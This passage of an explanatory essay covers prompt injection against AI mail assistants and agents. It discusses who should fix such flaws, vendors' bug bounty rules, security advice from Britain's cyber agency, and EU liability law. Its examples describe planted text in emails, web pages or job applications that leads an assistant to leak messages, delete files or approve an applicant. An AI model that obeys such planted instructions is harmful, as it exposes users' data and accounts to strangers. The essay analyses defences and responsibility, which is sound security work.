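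The agent must also have no easy way to send mail without the connector. If the ordinary mail program is open in the workspace, a misled agent can click "Send" there. Many older programs can be operated only through the screen, which TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* gives as the reason Microsoft offers agents whole PCs. An agent using such a program cannot be given only a narrow right, because it can do whatever the program's window allows.

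The agent also must not have access to the mailbox login. By default, Windows runs registered connectors inside the agent workspace. If a connector keeps the mailbox password there in a file the agent can open, the agent can sign in by itself and send any email. Writing about agents in companies, Microsoft's engineers make the same point about controls in general: "a control within reach is just one tool call away from being bypassed."

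Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft announced in October. They give an agent only the authority that an approved task needs, and they can expire when the task ends. Higher-impact actions can require a person's approval. Like Portico, Dynamic Permissions reduce how long an attacker can use a right. But the assistant must be able to send mail while it is answering Ruth, and Dynamic Permissions cannot limit that mail to her address unless the mail program offers a right that specific.

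## Who must fix the flaw and who is liable

Microsoft cannot make Windows restrict the assistant to one recipient until the mail program's developer provides a narrower function, and neither company can retrain a model that a third company supplies. If the assistant then sends the bank's message to the stranger, the user might say that any of the three companies is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings.

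The responsible party can mean whoever caused the theft. The stranger did so deliberately, though the theft also required the model to follow his text and the host to send the mail. It can also mean whoever could have prevented the theft at the lowest cost, whom legal economists call the "cheapest cost avoider". That was probably the mail program's developer, who only had to disable the send function while the assistant wrote a summary. Or it can mean whoever must repair the product or compensate the user, which depends on vendors' policies, contracts and the law.

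### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers outsiders for reporting flaws. Its rules are a good indication of which flaws the company accepts responsibility for fixing.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the AI programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs, an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and one that makes Google Home unlock a door. These rules are consistent if Google pays for the harmful effect and not for the injection alone, which is close to Thacker's position.

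Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes a similar distinction in Chrome's security FAQ. Google treats a strange or wrong answer as ordinary feedback, but an injection as a security bug if a web page makes the AI reveal information it shouldn't or do something the user didn't ask for. A researcher who reports one has to supply proof, such as a video and the files used.

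In December 2025, Parker offered up to $20,000 for reports on Chrome's agent that "demonstrate breaches in the security boundaries". The reward would presumably cover an injection that made the agent click on a site outside its permitted origins, but not one that misled the planning model if the critic then vetoed the action.

Google has since changed Chrome's other rewards twice. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut the base payment for memory errors to $500 after a surge of submissions produced with AI tools, while a complete exploit chain still earned up to $250,000. In October 2026 Google raised the base payment to $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). It also began offering up to $20,000 for certain escapes from the browser's sandbox, separate from the award for its agent.

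Microsoft's bounty for Copilot flaws paid between $250 and $30,000 in 2025. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reports that moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing, could earn up to $5,000. Under its December 2025 rules, Microsoft typically pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker, and it directs reports of flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. From February to March 2026, Microsoft offered the same $250 to $30,000 range for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but only to participants in a hacking event and only for flaws it rated critical or important.

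OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty program in March for problems that may not "meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak the user's data or take a harmful action, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI can therefore pay for a report of an attack on the model without first deciding that the host system has a bug. The highest award is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

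To qualify, an attack reported to OpenAI must work at least half the time. This saves OpenAI's engineers from chasing reports they cannot reproduce, but it excludes attacks that would be profitable in bulk. A malicious email that works one time in ten would not qualify, but if the assistants of 10,000 users read it, the attacker can expect about 1,000 successes. As models become more resistant, fewer attacks will qualify, even if the host system would still let a successful one do the same damage.

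OpenAI may also reward other reports that show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing check in the host has such a remedy, unlike a model's general tendency to follow planted text.

### Reports that vendors accepted or declined

Vendors readily accept that they should fix ordinary bugs in the code around a model. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel after Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17991* (2026) describes another flaw in Chrome's AI code, which failed to check untrusted input properly. An attacker who already controlled the process that displays web pages might have been able to use it to escape the sandbox. In both cases, engineers could find the faulty code and correct it.

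How vendors respond to reports of prompt injection depends more on how much the researcher demonstrates. Microsoft closed Rehberger's report about invisible characters as low severity, then opened a case when he sent a demonstration of the complete theft. It later accepted EchoLeak as a flaw in Copilot and gave it a CVE number, although the attack began by misleading a model. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on missing boundaries in Atlas because it did not include an end-to-end injection.

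A vendor that waits for a complete attack before acting avoids spending time on harmless oddities. But this practice rewards researchers more for finding a text that the next round of training may defeat than for finding the security gap that the text exploits.

A flaw isn't always fixed quickly, even after someone demonstrates a theft that exploits it. Anthropic released Cowork with the upload weakness that PromptArmor then demonstrated, and Anthropic's advice left users responsible for part of their own protection. Anthropic later fixed the weakness, which shows that it could prevent this theft without users' help.

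An older rule in Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* offers a reasonable test for when to blame the user. The rule covers pages that imitate parts of the browser, and the test is whether they would deceive a "reasonable and prudent" user, meaning someone who takes basic precautions but need not be a security expert. By that standard, a user might share the blame if she ignores a clear warning that her assistant is about to send a file to an unknown address, but she would not if she asks for a summary and sees no warning.

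The same FAQ describes XSSAuditor, a former Chrome filter that served as a "best-effort second line of defense" against malicious scripts on web pages. Google did not count bypasses of the filter as security bugs, and eventually removed it. Injection classifiers are best-effort defences too, so a vendor could reasonably decline a report that shows only how to get past one. But the vendor could not then rely on that classifier as the only barrier between a stranger's text and the user's mailbox.

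Outsiders will soon be able to examine more of these decisions. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to publish reports that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000 under its main programme. It will publish each report at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. The published reports will help researchers learn which flaws Google accepts, but not which reports it rejects.

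### When another company made the faulty part

Browser makers already have a routine for flaws in code that someone else wrote. Under a March 2025 version of its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google accepts reports about third-party components in Chrome but tells researchers to report them to the component's maintainer as well. Companies that build their own browsers on Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, must understand the code they ship. Chromium releases more than 400 security fixes a year, and its FAQ advises these companies to update within a few days of each Chrome release. For the flaw in Chrome's AI code, Rapid7 lists Chrome's update under 29 July 2026 and Microsoft Edge's under 31 July.

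This routine works because the maintainer can write a specific patch and everyone else can install it. A model supplier can rarely write such a patch against one planted sentence. Retraining may stop that sentence from working, but the application's developer then has to test the retrained model with her own tools and data.

Microsoft's practice of sending model flaws to OpenAI therefore solves only part of the problem. OpenAI can train the model to resist more attacks, but only Microsoft can change what Copilot retrieves or which images its page loads. Microsoft has accepted a broader duty for other third-party code. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft now rewards reports of flaws in such code where no bounty existed and promises to "do whatever it takes" to fix them. If that promise applied to a supplied model, Microsoft would have to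 close the route to the harm without waiting for the supplier to fix the model.

### What Britain's cyber security agency asks of designers

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix, and he sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have one. He wants the people who own a system's risks to accept that some risk will remain whatever product they buy, and to distrust any vendor who claims to "stop" such attacks.

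He advises designers to start with the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. For the mail assistant, this means deciding whether to let a stranger use the search and send functions. He says designers should then concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is too great, he writes, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

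One of his examples is a recruiter's system that scores job applications, where one candidate's application contains a hidden instruction to approve it. If the system only suggests whom to interview, the worst result may be a wasted interview. If it can also open other candidates' files and send mail, the same instruction could cause a data leak, even though the model is equally easy to mislead in both cases.

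David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so failed calls may reveal him before one succeeds. Logging would work less well against someone who practises on his own account first, because the victim's logs would then contain only the finished attack.

He fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. Since he expects no complete fix inside the model, better defaults for assistants would mostly have to come from the host system.

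The advice is not binding, though it follows a European technical standard for the security of AI systems. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, but that request created no duties either.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that sell software in the EU, including the maker of a mail client. Under the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

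From then on, the mail client's maker must assess its product's security risks, take due care when it integrates components from others, and provide security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must inform the component's maker or maintainer and also deal with the vulnerability in its own product. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a model on its supplier's servers, because the Act covers remote processing only where the product's manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design.

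The Act also requires products to come to market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". If a model's tendency to follow planted instructions counts as such a vulnerability, probably no current assistant that reads mail from strangers could comply. If the vulnerability is the harmful effect, as in Google's bounty rules, the maker can comply by blocking the route to that effect. The second reading fits better with the Act's other requirements, which include limiting the attack surface and reducing the impact of an incident. Thacker and Miessler's argument over terminology could therefore have legal consequences.

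### The Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act does not determine who compensates the user. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers software as a product and applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected that date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

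The user must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, which do not include the most common result of prompt injection.

| What the misled mail assistant does to a private user | Covered by the directive? |
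|---|---|
| Deletes her family photographs | Yes, as destruction of data not used for work |
| Deletes documents she uses for her work | No |
| Sends the bank's message to a stranger | Not by itself |
| Leaks a message, which causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes, if she proves the connection |
| Pays a false invoice from her account | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

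She would have to rely on other law for the leaked message. The directive leaves the EU's data protection rules in force, and those rules let people claim compensation from companies that break them. A company whose data leaked through an attack like EchoLeak could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it.

Suppose planted text makes the assistant delete the photographs, and the mail client's maker uses another firm's model. The maker is liable for a defective product even if the defect came from a component it chose to integrate. The model probably counts as a component even though it runs elsewhere, because the directive includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the model was defective and made the mail client defective, the model's supplier is liable too, and the user can claim the full amount from either company.

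The model supplier escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the mail client's design. It could argue that an assistant asked for a summary should never have had the right to delete anything. The mail client's maker can't escape liability in the same way by arguing that the model should have ignored the stranger. The directive therefore puts more of the burden on the company that builds the host, which could also have withheld the delete function most easily.

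That company cannot shift the blame to the attacker, because a third party's act does not reduce its liability. It could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence seems weak, because researchers have described this general type of attack since 2022, and the defence does not cover a defect that was discoverable but that nobody knew how to remove. The company also cannot argue that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from software, or a missing safety update, within its control. A model update that it allowed its supplier to install would probably fall under this rule.

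The user's own fault can reduce her compensation. If she approved a clear request to delete the photographs, the maker would presumably argue that she was at fault, and a court would have to consider whether people still read such requests after approving hundreds of them. A liability exclusion in the terms of service would not help the maker. But a prominent warning about planted text might, because courts consider warnings and instructions when deciding how much safety she could expect.

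She would find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a model. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the tool-call logs that David C recommends keeping. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company rebuts it.

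After paying her, the mail client's maker can try to recover money from the model supplier. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to review their supplier contracts before the directive applies, because contracts can still affect how companies divide the cost. The directive mentions one such agreement, in which a manufacturer waives its claim against a small software supplier. The largest model developers are far too big for that provision, and a mail client's maker would have to negotiate with them from a weaker position.

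OpenClaw's owners may have nobody to claim against, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold a mail client containing OpenClaw's code would probably be liable for its own product. Courts have not settled these points under the new directive, and cannot until a product marketed after 8 December 2026 causes damage.
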